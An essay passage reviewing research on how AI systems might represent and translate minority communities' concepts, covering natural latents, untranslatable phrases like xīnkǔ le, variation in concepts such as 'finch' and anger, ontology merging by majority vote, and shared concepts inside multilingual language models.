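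*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains how natural latents bear on the pointers problem. If a person's variable is a natural latent and an AI's variables mediate between the same observations, some function must turn the AI's variables into the person's. This holds even if the AI and the person disagree about the rest of the world, but someone would still have to find the function.

Wentworth and Lorell also give a numerical example. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the batches, and the winning side is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same winner. Before any flips, Carol has one bit of uncertainty about the winner. After seeing one batch, she has an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty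 about the other's winner. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

The example also shows that translation may work in only one direction. Someone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always tell which side wins, but someone who knows only that heads won can't tell whether the coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time or 95 per cent. The winning side doesn't mediate, because the batches also have the coin's bias in common. A community could therefore easily express outsiders' terms in its own concepts, even though those concepts can't be recovered from the outsiders' terms.

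### Natural latents and communities

The theorem suggests which concepts communities can safely put in a common core. Suppose the burrows at either end of Moutohorā give about the same estimate of how densely petrels nest on the island, and the two sets of burrows have nothing else in common. Nesting density is then close to a natural latent. If Ngāti Awa and visiting biologists make the same predictions about the burrows, each group should be able to translate the other's idea of how well the birds are doing.

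Kaitiakitanga is a harder case. Let X₁ be the birds and X₂ the tribe's activities on the island. Nobody could tell from the birds alone whether anyone was exercising kaitiakitanga, because petrels might be just as numerous if rangers managed the island. The concept is therefore not redundant across X₁ and X₂.

Two harvests, some years apart, might work better as the parts. Someone who knew what to look for might be able to tell from either one whether the elders were passing on the skill, so kaitiakitanga might come closer to being a natural latent across harvests. But the theorem requires both sides to make the same predictions, and rangers who never attend a harvest may have no predictions about what happens there.

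This requirement is strict. The theorem still holds approximately when mediation and redundancy are slightly off, but small disagreements in predictions can sometimes go with large differences in the latent variables. According to *condensation and relevance*, a related theory called condensation has the same problem, because it also assumes that the observers agree on some objective observations, such as instrument readings.

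Some concepts depend on events that left few traces. Water samples from Ōkahu Bay, for example, would not reveal who is buried beside it. Two elders who know the history might give the same account, so an AI could learn who is buried there from either of them. Even then, it might learn only which things the elders call tapu. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* warns that an AI needs to do more than track human concepts in quotation marks if it is to pursue what people value.

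The theorem can identify concepts that are safe to share, but it can't prove that the others are untranslatable. Its guarantee covers every latent variable that Ben could use, even one as strange as a complete record of X₁. Real neighbours have much more in common than the guarantee assumes, and they can ask each other questions, so they may still be able to translate a concept that fails the theorem's conditions.

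Wentworth and Lorell also did not test any real community's concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a basic tool, with everyday concepts such as "tree" likely to need more complicated structures built from them. Kaitiakitanga depends so heavily on other concepts that it would probably need even more complicated structures.

### Unalignability and xīnkǔ le

In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) go beyond claiming the loss of a guarantee and argue that some concepts have no faithful translation. They try to define this precisely.

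Their main example is xīnkǔ le, a Mandarin phrase that acknowledges someone's effort. English translations include "good job" and "you've worked hard". Hsieh and Lian distinguish four uses: superiors can say it to subordinates, colleagues can say it to each other, people use it in service encounters, and it can be ironic. The phrase conveys something about rank and what people owe each other, which "good job" mostly doesn't. An employee who said "good job" to the head of the company might sound presumptuous.

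Hsieh and Lian represent a concept by the contexts in which people use it. A language model turns each occurrence of a phrase into a point in a space, and these points together form the phrase's "usage cloud". A good translation should map one phrase's cloud to another's so that the average use of the first lands within a small distance ε of the average use of the second. The mapping should also preserve which uses are close together and which are far apart, with an average error in the order of neighbours below some limit δ. If no mapping meets both conditions, the pair is "unalignable".

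In a simplified version with two dimensions, the four uses of xīnkǔ le might sit at the corners of a square, at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), with their centre at (1, 1). Suppose an English phrase has only one use, also at (1, 1). The centres match exactly, but the translation moves all four uses to the same point and loses the differences between them. Most translation tests compare a model's output with one or a few reference translations, so a model that always wrote "good job" could get full marks if the reference translations did the same.

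Unalignable pairs can arise when one language lacks a distinction that another makes all the time, such as the grades of politeness in Japanese verbs. They can also arise when a word changes so much that no single translation fits its whole history. The Mandarin word qíng now means "feeling" or "affection", but in classical texts it mostly meant the facts of a situation. A model that learned mainly from recent text could read the modern meaning into classical texts, and could misread a community's older recordings in the same way.

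One weakness of the definition, as an account of what people can translate, is that it depends on the model that produced the clouds. The same pair could be alignable for one model and unalignable for another. Hsieh and Lian accept this and consider it useful because it shows how a particular model handles a concept. But it also means that a failure to align may come from the model rather than the two languages.

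The definition also compares one phrase with one other phrase, but a good interpreter might use several English phrases, such as "thank you for all your work" to a colleague, "thanks" to a courier and something drier for the ironic use. Together, these could preserve much of the pattern. English readers would still miss that Mandarin speakers use a single phrase for all of these, which may be part of what makes it meaningful. Hsieh and Lian recommend that tests include several reference translations for different social situations, which suggests they also see a use for more than one phrase.

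### Evidence from translation tests

Hsieh and Lian support their argument with a preliminary test in which Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash translated between English and 204 languages. Language family and the amount of text available in a language were both significant predictors of the model's scores. For translation out of English, each accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation, though these shares overlap because some families consist mostly of languages with little text. Script was not a significant predictor, which suggests that unfamiliar writing systems were not the model's main difficulty.

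The model translated only ten sentences per language, in a single run. Script still accounted for 17 per cent of the variation, so the test may have been too small to detect a real effect. Some scores in *LingBench++* (2025) for the same model and test suggest that script matters a great deal. For translation into Acehnese, an Indonesian language, the model scored 46 out of 100 in the Latin script and 6 in the Arabic script. Researchers who worked on the original test warned that the effect of script is hard to separate from the effect of how much text is available.

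A more basic problem is that these scores measure how closely a translation matches a reference. Hsieh and Lian themselves argue that such scores can't detect when a concept's pattern of uses is lost. Low scores for a language family therefore don't show that its concepts can't be aligned, because the model may just be weak in those languages.

The test did find that the model failed to produce a usable translation about ten times as often when translating from English as when translating into it, which matters for small communities. For Bambara, a West African language, *LingBench++* gives scores of 42 for translation into English and 2 for translation from English. A system like this could interpret much of what a Bambara speaker wrote but be unable to explain that interpretation in Bambara, so the speaker could not easily check it.

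Hsieh and Lian also report results on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, which contestants can solve without already knowing the language. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best on language isolates, which have no known relatives, averaging 0.70, compared with 0.55 on Indo-European languages and 0.25 on South American ones. Hsieh and Lian suggest that the model struggles with languages whose structure is far from what it has learned. The high score for isolates does not fit this explanation well, unless those languages happen to have familiar structures. The amount of available text may again explain part of the pattern.

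Their last piece of evidence comes from Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan's Orchid Island. They trained nine models to translate between Yami and Mandarin. In some runs, they restricted part of the training to the small set of neurons that seemed most specific to Yami. This worked no better than choosing the same number of neurons at random. The difference was 0.29 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. Training without the restriction did 3.75 points better than training the Yami neurons.

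Hsieh and Lian had found that the models' activations grouped Yami with related languages and with others that have little text. They take the two results as a sign that a model can contain information about a language even when developers can't easily use that information. But they acknowledge that their method may have found neurons that recognise Yami instead of ones that help to translate it. The experiment also tested a whole language, not particular concepts such as xīnkǔ le.

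They concede that, on their evidence, more data might still fix the problem. One of their predictions could help settle this. English and Mandarin both have enormous amounts of text, including informal text, so if models still translate informal conversation between them worse than formal writing, a shortage of data can't be the reason. Xīnkǔ le is a convincing example of what a translation can lose, but nobody has shown how many concepts are like it, or that a better model couldn't handle them.

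### Borrowing, explaining and asking

A system won't be able to translate some concepts well. Hsieh and Lian recommend that tests accept "no faithful gloss" as an answer, so that models have no incentive to invent an equivalent. But that answer alone isn't enough for a user or an AI that has to make a decision.

*Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways to translate expressions that have no direct equivalent. One example is the Spanish word *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. A translator can borrow the word, borrow it and add an explanation, paraphrase it as something like "a long meal discussion", or translate it literally as "a long over-table". The translator can also offer several alternatives, or substitute something with a similar effect, such as an English tongue-twister for a Japanese one.

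The researchers used GPT-4o to write Spanish and Japanese sentences that were hard to translate, then to translate them into English, once by each method and once without special instructions. Bilingual participants ranked the seven versions. On average, they preferred the borrowed word with an explanation and ranked the borrowed word alone last, often because it seemed incomplete. But borrowing did better for customs, and alternatives did best for words like "uncle". Participants favored explanations more when they imagined a textbook and less when they imagined a film.

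Reviewers in a PREreview report on the study pointed out that sentences written by a language model may already be biased towards English. They also noted that the participants were bilingual but had to judge the translations as if they knew only English. The study measured what people liked, but not whether readers could use "sobremesa" correctly afterwards, which would be a better test for an AI that has to act on a concept.

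Borrowing a word has the advantage of not implying that the translator has found an equivalent. But readers tend to fill a borrowed word with a concept they already have, as when scientists told McAllister and colleagues that "we're all kaitiaki now". A bad explanation can make this worse, as when Parliament's definition of kaitiakitanga gave the wrong meaning legal force.

A good explanation may have to be long, since explaining a concept like kaitiakitanga means explaining several others. An AI will probably learn more if the explanation includes past decisions. The closures at Lake Taupō and Ōkahu Bay, with the reasons for each, show that a rāhui can be placed to protect people from sewage or out of respect for the dead, which a one-line definition would not convey.

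Even a long explanation will not cover every case, so the system sometimes has to ask. DataScientia, a project at the University of Trento, describes a procedure for finding lexical gaps. Two translators go through a list of words and definitions in one language and look for those that have no equivalent in another, and a specialist in the second language checks their work. Translators who start from an English list can find English concepts that Māori has no word for, but they need a Māori list to find concepts, such as whakapapa, that English has no word for.

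Questions also take people's time. A simple rule is to ask when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the system has misunderstood in a way that matters, L is the harm that would result, and c is the burden of asking. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that would take a community 500 hours to fix. The expected loss is 10 hours, so a meeting that takes two hours of members' time is worth holding. If the mistake would be permanent, even a very small chance of it may justify asking.

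But the system has to estimate p, and it may put p close to zero if it has never learned of a concept. Variational awareness should help by leading the system to expect practices to differ more than they do in its data. Members also need a way to object without being asked, because the worst misunderstandings may be ones the system has no evidence of.

A community may prefer not to explain a concept to outsiders, as Alice Walker's parents did, but outsiders can still respect its decisions. Boat owners who know nothing about tapu can stay out of Ōkahu Bay when Māori authorities close it, because they only need to know the place, the dates and who has the authority to decide. An AI could work the same way, by submitting its plan to the people who use the concept and accepting their answer even if they give no reason. Without the reasons, it could not predict their next answer with much confidence,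 so it would have to ask each time.

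## How far people's concepts differ, and whether an average resembles anyone's

People who defend a single concept system assume that most people's concepts are fairly close to it, and those who want a value model for each community assume that members of a community have fairly similar concepts. Psychologists and linguists have measured how far people's concepts differ, mostly for ordinary words, and their results cast doubt on both assumptions.

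### Counting the versions of "finch"

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of common concepts exist among Americans. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person one target word, the name of one of ten animals or ten US politicians. Someone whose word was "finch" saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Each pair appeared twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not choosing at random.

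The researchers then sorted people into groups by their answers. A single group would predict the answers badly, while a separate group for each person would fit them perfectly but explain nothing. To balance the two, they used a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, which assigns people to groups one at a time. Before the model takes any answers into account, the person who comes after the first n joins an existing group of x people with probability x/(n + 1) and starts a new group with probability 1/(n + 1). After 99 people, for example, the chance of a new group is one in 100. The model adds a group only when some people's answers differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain.

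With up to 100 people for each word, the model found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. A sample of that size misses rare versions, so the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. In its simpler form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 people fall into ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is about 14. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions.

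To check this result, 1,000 other people in the United States were asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The number of versions of each concept was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Two people can be likely to share a version of a concept even when many versions exist. If 80 per cent of people hold one version and the rest divide equally among twenty rare ones, two people chosen at random will hold the same version about 64 per cent of the time. That probability is the sum of the squared proportions of people holding each version. In the study, it ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

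These figures also limit how common the leading version of a concept can be, since its share can't exceed the square root of the chance that two people match. For the animal with a 14 per cent chance of a match, at most 37 per cent of people hold the leading version, so a majority concept system would describe that animal in a way that most Americans don't share. For the animal with a 70 per cent chance, at least 70 per cent of people hold the leading version, and a majority system would suit most of them.

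Participants were mostly unaware of this variety. For each pair, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer, and their guesses averaged about two-thirds almost regardless of how many actually agreed. Even when practically nobody else gave the same answer, most participants thought they were in the majority. Their guesses rose reliably only for questions on which more than about 80 per cent of people agreed. Developers who judge an AI's concepts by what seems normal to them could easily make the same mistake, and so could judges. Marti and colleagues mention that the US Supreme Court once classed the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes because it held that the law should follow the "ordinary meaning" of words.

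The study measures similarity and associated features, though, and people can differ on both while using a word to refer to the same things. Two people may disagree about whether Joe Biden is more like Barack Obama or Richard Nixon, but they are talking about the same man. Many of the differences would also fail the two-outcomes test. For example, believing that seals are graceful affects what someone wants only if they value seals for their grace.

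The study probably underestimated the variety for other reasons too. All the participants were in the United States, and 36 questions about ten familiar things can detect only large differences. People also tend to disagree more about unusual cases. The linguist William Labov, whom Marti and colleagues cite, found that people agreed less about oddly shaped cups and bowls than about typical ones. An AI that acts on a concept for years will meet many unusual cases, so a concept that seemed to suit everyone in testing might not suit them later.

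### Anger and its neighbours

Differences between languages are easier to study on a large scale, because linguists have compiled dictionaries and word lists for thousands of them. In 2019 a team of psychologists and linguists used these records to compare 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. *From Text to Thought* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2021) describes their method, which relies on colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. English speakers use "funny" for both "humorous" and "odd", and Russian speakers use *ruka* for both "arm" and "hand". People often use one word for things they regard as similar, so the number of languages that colexify two concepts is a rough measure of how close those concepts are.

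For each language family, the team drew a network of emotions, linking two emotions when languages in the family had one word for both. They then looked for clusters of closely linked emotions. These clusters varied between families more than three times as much as clusters of colours did. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of southern China and Southeast Asia, but closer to grief in the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019), Austronesian languages associate surprise with fear, while Tai-Kadai languages associate it with hoping and wanting.

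English speakers mostly connect "anger" with rage and wrath. Kučera and Mehl (2022) report in *Beyond English* that anger is closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and closer to pride in Austronesian languages. If developers told an AI to reduce anger, speakers of these languages might have different ideas of what it should reduce.

However, the evidence for any one of these links can be thin. In the colexification database, *Colexifications for "ENVY" and "ANGER"* (CLICS³) lists only four language varieties with a single word for both. Two are dialects of Dargwa, the only Nakh-Daghestanian examples. *Colexifications for "ANGER" and "HATE"* (CLICS³) lists seven varieties, including Finnish, Hawaiian and Rapa Nui. So the link between anger and envy may depend largely on how people speak in one small area, and it would be rash to apply it to every speaker of a related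 language.

The families also had much in common. Emotions generally grouped by whether they were pleasant and, less strongly, by how much they aroused the body. Geographically closer families had more similar networks, which suggests that ways of classifying emotions spread through common ancestry, trade and conquest. A lingua franca might therefore work better with terms such as "unpleasant" and "agitated" than with "anger", although these terms would leave out much of what each community means.

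Using one word for two concepts doesn't show that speakers confuse them. English speakers use "funny" to mean both amusing and strange, but they can tell the two apart. The database also lists words under headings such as ANGER, so it can't show concepts that have no heading. Jackson and colleagues warn that languages don't correspond neatly to cultures, since a culture may use several languages or share one with many other cultures.

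Kučera and Mehl give examples of this within English. Australians connect "old" more with age and Americans more with the past, while "human" is closer to human rights for Australians and to life and love for Americans. They also summarise research in *Nature Human Behaviour* that compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages by looking at which other words have similar uses. Words for quantity, time and kinship, such as "four", "day" and "son", matched well across languages, but words for actions, emotions and values, such as "praise", matched much less well. Anyone stating an AI's goals in common terms will need many words of the second kind.

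### Climate and word meanings

The reasons meanings differ are less clear. Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* that climate is one of them. For 1,016 concepts in 53 languages, they used the statistics of written text to measure how strongly people associate each concept with 13 aspects of experience, including colour, smell, number, emotion and social life. They then tested whether languages from similar climates had similar patterns of association, after allowing for geographical distance, shared ancestry and culture.

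For the 29 languages with complete data, these four factors together accounted for 38 per cent of the variation between languages, and climate had the strongest independent effect. Words in languages from the tropics tended to have stronger associations with smell and social life, while those in languages from cold and temperate regions had stronger associations with emotion and touch. This held for words in general, not only for words such as "sun" or "warm". Climate also predicted differences in ratings by 253 speakers of eight languages, and in one brain region's activity when 86 people listened to their native languages.

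These are correlations from fairly small samples. Eight languages form only 28 pairs, and the brain scans covered about two people per language. The text study also gave each language a single location, which is crude for languages like English and Spanish that are spoken in many climates. Fu and colleagues add that all the languages they studied belong to societies that have modernised to some degree, so the study may have overestimated the effect of climate and underestimated that of culture.

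If they are right, some conceptual differences come from surroundings that people take for granted. Nobody would think to tell an AI that rainfall has influenced their idea of a father, so an AI that relied on asking people about their concepts would probably miss such differences.

### Variation within a community

The ratings also show how much speakers of the same language differ. Participants rated 207 basic words on the 13 aspects. About 66 per cent of the variation in their ratings was common to everyone, and only about 4 per cent was specific to a language. The other 30 per cent presumably came from differences between individuals and from careless or inconsistent answers.

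The first figure supports defenders of a single concept system, since it suggests that people have much in common. But the variety within groups is a problem for them too, because "the majority's concept" may itself be a collection of different concepts. A system supposedly built around the majority could therefore fail to fit its members either.

Using a separate model for each community has a similar problem. Replacing the single average with eight, one for each language, would account for only about 4 of the 34 percentage points that the single average misses. The other 30 or so would still be differences among speakers of the same language.

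Supporters of separate models can object that the researchers used a standard list of words that nearly all languages have, such as words for parts of the body, which leaves out concepts like tapu. They can also argue that differences between communities matter more than differences of the same size between individuals. It matters little whether two neighbours have the same idea of a finch, but Māori authorities close bays because of tapu. Community members who understand tapu somewhat differently may still accept their elders' decision about a particular beach. A community's model could then represent how the community settles hard cases, which would be more useful than an average of its members' ideas.

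Another option is to group people by their concepts, as the restaurant model did, instead of by language or nationality. This would reduce the variation within each group. But giving similar answers about finches doesn't make people a community. They may never have met, and they have no shared practices and no way to object together if an AI gets their concept wrong.

### Averages on a line

Suppose two groups of people have different ideas of when a dinner guest is on time. Everyone in the first group picks a time within ten minutes of the stated hour, and everyone in the second picks a time within ten minutes of one hour after that. If the groups are equally large and their members' answers are spread evenly around these times, the mean is 30 minutes after the stated hour, which is at least 20 minutes away from anyone's idea of being on time. A guest who arrived then would be late for the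 first group and early for the second.

If the first group supplies 90 per cent of the people, the mean becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 60, or 6 minutes after the stated hour. This is well within the majority's range but 54 minutes from the centre of the minority's.

If the minority has a share w and the groups' centres are a distance D apart, the mean is wD from the majority's centre and (1 − w)D from the minority's. For the dinner guests, the mean falls in the gap between the groups only if each group has more than a sixth of the weight. So a blended concept system matches nobody when the groups are similar in size, but is hard to distinguish from the majority's concepts when the minority is small. People from the majority could then test the system thoroughly and find nothing strange.

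How developers count errors also affects which kind of average they get. In the 90/10 case, ignoring the spread within each group, the blend of 6 minutes has an average squared error of 324, compared with 360 for the stated hour. Developers who minimise squared error will therefore choose the blend. But the average error in plain minutes is 10.8 for the blend and 6 for the stated hour, so minimising that error leads to the majority's version. Neither choice gives the minority's guests a usable time.

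Partial pooling is also riskier for a community with few texts when there are two clusters, because moving the community's estimate towards the overall average may take it out of the right cluster and into the gap between the two.

An average can fail to resemble anyone even when people don't fall into clusters. Marti and colleagues credit this observation to the psychologists Tucker and Messick, who made it in 1963 about the "average person" in studies of perception. Suppose a concept has ten unrelated features, and a third of people are close to the average on each one. Then only (1/3)¹⁰ of people, or about one in 59,000, are close to the average on all ten. Features are usually related, so the true share would be higher, but an average over many features may still describe very few people.

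### A majority that contradicts itself

A concept system also has logical rules, such as that nobody can be both a guest and a member of the household. If people vote on each statement separately, the result may break these rules even if every voter's answers follow them.

Porello and Endriss (2014), in *Ontology merging as social choice*, study this by treating the merging of ontologies as an election. Each participant submits a consistent list of statements, and a rule decides which of them go into the merged list. Their example has three participants and four abstract concepts, which we can turn into a dispute at a housing office. Suppose three communities all accept two definitions:

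- A household member is a relative who lives in the house.
- No guest is a household member.

Tomas is a godson who lodges with a family during school terms. The first community counts godsons as relatives and thinks Tomas lives in the house, so it calls him a household member. The second also counts him as a relative but thinks he really lives with his parents, so it calls him a guest. The third thinks he lives in the house but doesn't count godsons as relatives, so it also calls him a guest. In the table, "no" means only that a community doesn't assert the statement.

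| | Tomas is a relative | Tomas lives in the house | Tomas is a household member | Tomas is a guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Community 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Community 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The majority view contradicts itself, even though each community's view is consistent. By majority vote, Tomas is a relative who lives in the house, which makes him a household member by the first definition. But the majority also calls him a guest, and by the second definition no guest is a household member. An AI that used the merged list could argue equally well for granting or refusing the family a bedroom for Tomas.

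The contradiction takes three statements about Tomas: that he is a relative, that he lives in the house and that he is a guest. Any two of these are compatible, and two communities accept each one, but no community accepts all three. Majority voting can't produce a contradiction between just two statements, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have had to submit a contradictory list. Porello and Endriss, building on work by Nehring and Puppe, prove that when everyone shares the same definitions, majority voting never produces a contradiction if and only if every possible contradiction contains one that needs at most two of the disputed statements.

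A higher threshold can also prevent contradictions. Suppose no contradiction needs more than k statements, and a statement is accepted only if more than (k − 1)/k of the voters support it. Then fewer than 1/k of the voters don't support any given accepted statement, so at least one voter must support all k. No consistent voter could do that if the k statements contradicted one another. For Tomas, the threshold would have to be above two-thirds, and none of the statements about him would pass. For contradictions that need ten statements, it would have to be above 90 per cent, and few concepts from a small community would get that much support.

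### Keeping everything or only what everyone accepts

Porello and Endriss also ask which merging rules would be fair. They consider four conditions:

- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which participant submitted which list.
- *Neutrality*: if exactly the same participants accept two statements, the rule treats the two alike.
- *Independence*: whether a statement goes into the merged list depends only on who accepts that statement.
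- *Semantic unanimity*: anything that follows from every participant's list must also follow from the merged list.

Semantic unanimity covers cases where people agree but use different words. For example, three communities might all accept that "sofa", "couch" and "settee" mean the same thing, but one records a piece of furniture as a sofa, another as a couch and the third as a settee. No description has a majority, so majority voting drops all three. The merged list then does not imply that the furniture is a sofa, although everyone agrees that it is.

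Their Proposition 3.17 states that only two rules meet all four conditions. One is the union rule, which keeps every statement that at least one participant accepts. The other is the "indiscriminate" rule, which accepts every statement under consideration, whether or not anyone submitted it.

The proof is a larger version of the sofa example. Under anonymity, neutrality and independence, a rule can depend only on how many participants accept a statement, so we can describe it by listing the numbers of participants for which it accepts a statement. Suppose there are n participants and some number k, between 1 and n, is not on the list. Take one object and n words that everyone agrees mean the same thing. Let exactly k participants apply each word to the object, arranged in a circle so that everyone applies at least one word.

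Each participant can then infer that all n words apply, so semantic unanimity requires the merged list to imply this too. But each of these descriptions has exactly k supporters, so the rule rejects them all, and nothing else in the merged list implies them. This is a contradiction, so the rule must accept descriptions with any number of supporters from 1 to n. It is then the union rule, unless it also accepts descriptions with no supporters, which makes it the indiscriminate rule. Adding the mild condition that the merged list may contain only what somebody submitted leaves just the union rule.

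The union rule keeps every minority concept, but it doesn't prevent contradictions. It would record Tomas as both a household member and a guest. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an AI that reasoned strictly from such a list could justify any decision.

Porello and Endriss adapt an earlier result to show what happens if we insist on consistency instead. Suppose the merged list must be consistent and include every submitted statement that follows from it, and the merging rule must be anonymous and meet somewhat weaker versions of neutrality and independence. Then the only possible rule is to keep exactly the statements that every participant accepts.

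At the housing office, that would keep the two definitions and nothing about Tomas. With many communities, it would remove every concept that only a minority uses, and even a statement that 99 out of 100 communities accept. Such a short list might be enough for a lingua franca if the communities keep the rest of their concepts elsewhere, but it would be nearly useless as an AI's complete concept system.

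### Relaxing a condition

Merging may still work despite these results, because we may not want all the conditions they assume. Independence is the easiest to give up, because it forbids a rule from rejecting a statement that conflicts with a more popular one, and rejecting such a statement is often sensible.

One procedure that Porello and Endriss suggest ranks statements by how many participants accept them. It then adds them to a list in that order, skipping any that would contradict statements already on the list. The resulting list is always consistent, and it includes minority statements when nothing more popular conflicts with them. For example, a statement about tapu would be included if other communities had said nothing incompatible with it.

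However, the procedure needs a way to break ties, and whoever sets the tie-breaking order can in effect choose which community's view the AI will use. After the two definitions, three statements about Tomas have two supporters each. If "relative" and "lives in the house" come first, the procedure has to skip "guest" and reaches the first community's view. It reaches the second community's view if "relative" and "guest" come first, and the third's if "lives in the house" and "guest" come first.

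Another procedure is to choose the consistent list that leaves out the fewest submitted statements, counting a statement once for each participant who accepted it. This gives the first community's view of Tomas, which leaves out only the two votes for "guest", while either of the other communities' views would leave out three votes.

But the first community wins only because it listed "household member" as a separate statement, which already followed from its other statements and the definition. Without it, the three views would tie. A community can therefore gain influence by spelling out what its beliefs imply. This would be a serious flaw if the lists came from written text, because some communities write far more than others.

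Porello and Endriss present these procedures as building blocks that are not yet ready for practical use. A developer could probably design a better one, perhaps with special protection for the statements that matter most to a small community. But choosing a procedure would still mean deciding whose statements to give up when they conflict, and no procedure can make that decision neutral.

### Whose word is "guest"?

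The more basic limitation is that Porello and Endriss assume a common vocabulary, setting aside the problem of matching one participant's terms with another's. At the housing office, all three communities accept the same definitions of "household member" and "guest" and disagree only about how to classify Tomas. Communities with different concept systems may disagree about the definitions themselves, or have no concept of a household at all. Much of what such communities dispute is which words mean the same thing, and the theorem applies only after someone has settled that.

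In one respect, this makes the situation worse than the theorem suggests. If someone has translated "kaitiaki" as "guardian" before the vote, even the union rule can't include the original concept, because nobody has submitted it. The merged list may be consistent and include everything on the ballot but still omit what the community meant.

Dropping the assumption makes things easier in another respect, because some contradictions may come from using one word for several concepts. Suppose the second community uses "guest" for anyone who has another home to return to, while the first uses it only for visitors who are not part of the household. Tomas can then be a guest in the second community's sense and a household member in the first's. If the merged list labelled each term with the community it came from, it could keep every community's statements without contradiction, since no two communities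 would be using the same term.

Even with the labels, the housing office still has to decide whether to count Tomas when it allocates bedrooms. It could specify which sense of "guest" its rule uses, or translate between the senses, though some concepts may have no good translation. It could also write a rule that avoids the word, such as one bedroom for anyone who sleeps in the house at least 150 nights a year. All three communities could apply that rule to Tomas and get the same answer, whether or not they considered it fair.

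## What current language models do with minority concepts

A chatbot that describes a Māori lake in terms of stewardship may never have learned the Māori concepts, or it may have learned them but use them only when something in the conversation prompts it to. A user can't easily tell which. If the chatbot never learned the concepts, its developers need new data, but if it did, a line in the prompt might be enough to make it use them. The first question is whether models store one set of concepts for all languages or several.

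### Patching one concept into another

Several research groups have suggested that language models convert text from any language into a common internal form, process it there and convert the result into the language of the answer. Concept patching tests this by replacing part of a model's processing with activations from a different task. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, used it on EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model that learned mainly from text in European languages. One of their examples goes like this:

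1. The researchers show the model five Spanish words with their English translations, followed by *molino*, "mill". They record the activations for *molino* from a middle layer (a stage of the model's processing) onward.
2. They do the same for "mill" in other language pairs, such as Polish to Russian, and average the recordings.
3. They ask the model to translate *seelik*, Estonian for "skirt", into French. While it does so, they overwrite the activations for *seelik* with the averages for "mill".
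4. The model writes *moulin*, the French for "mill".

Neither Estonian nor French contributed to the average. If the model had a separate concept of a mill for each language, activations from Spanish and Polish shouldn't have led to the French word.

The full experiment used 256 pairs of nouns and 26 versions of the model saved during training. In a French-to-English test, for example, the averages came from 42 language pairs, none of which included French or English. For most target languages, patching produced the right word at least about as often as ordinary translation, even early in training. So EuroLLM seems to have a shared set of concepts, at least for these nouns.

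How well a language connects to that set depends on its share of the training data. English made up half of the data for most of the training, Spanish and French about 6 per cent each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1 per cent each. The model had no Swahili or Welsh data and mostly couldn't translate words from or into either language. Patching also helped more when the output was in English than in Chinese, and more in Chinese than in Russian, which had the smallest share of the three. Rare words came out right less often than common ones, and some almost never did.

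The averages also changed which meaning the model used. The French word *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. In ordinary translation the model wrote "avocado", but with patching it wrote "attorney", because the average kept the meaning the other languages shared. This shows how an average can remove a meaning that only one language attaches to a word, but the researchers did the averaging themselves, so it doesn't show that the model averages its own concepts.

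The experiment can't show what happens to concepts that have no translation, because its nouns came from a list that people had already translated into 13 languages. A word like whakapapa would be hard to include in such a list. Bremerman and colleagues looked for a large collection of untranslatable expressions to use in experiments and found none. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a method that uses models' internal representations to distinguish words that have a single-word translation from words that don't. This suggests that models don't simply represent every word as its nearest foreign equivalent, although a model could represent a word distinctively without having learned what it means.

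### How much the languages share

Some languages join the common space less fully than others. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) gave Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from 2024, the same 1,000 sentences in five languages and plotted the activations at every layer. The activations for the different languages started apart, moved together in the middle layers and separated again towards the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, but Japanese and Korean never fully joined the others. The researchers found the same pattern in other models.

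In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) question whether the middle layers are independent of language at all. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and calculated the average position of each language inside Llama 3.2 1B. At the start, middle and end of the model, at least 98 per cent of sentences were closest to the average of their own language. A simple classifier could also tell about 200 languages apart at every layer, with an average score between 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1.

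Martins and Dunn accept that these results are compatible with a common set of concepts. This model uses a list of 2,048 numbers at each layer, which has room for both a text's subject and its language. A model that holds a mixture of meanings would need some record of the language or community to select the right one. But a model could record that a text is in Māori without understanding it, and still take "kaitiaki" to mean "guardian".

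Apart from some checks on other models, all three experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far smaller than the largest current models. The experiments also compared languages rather than communities.

### English meanings in other languages

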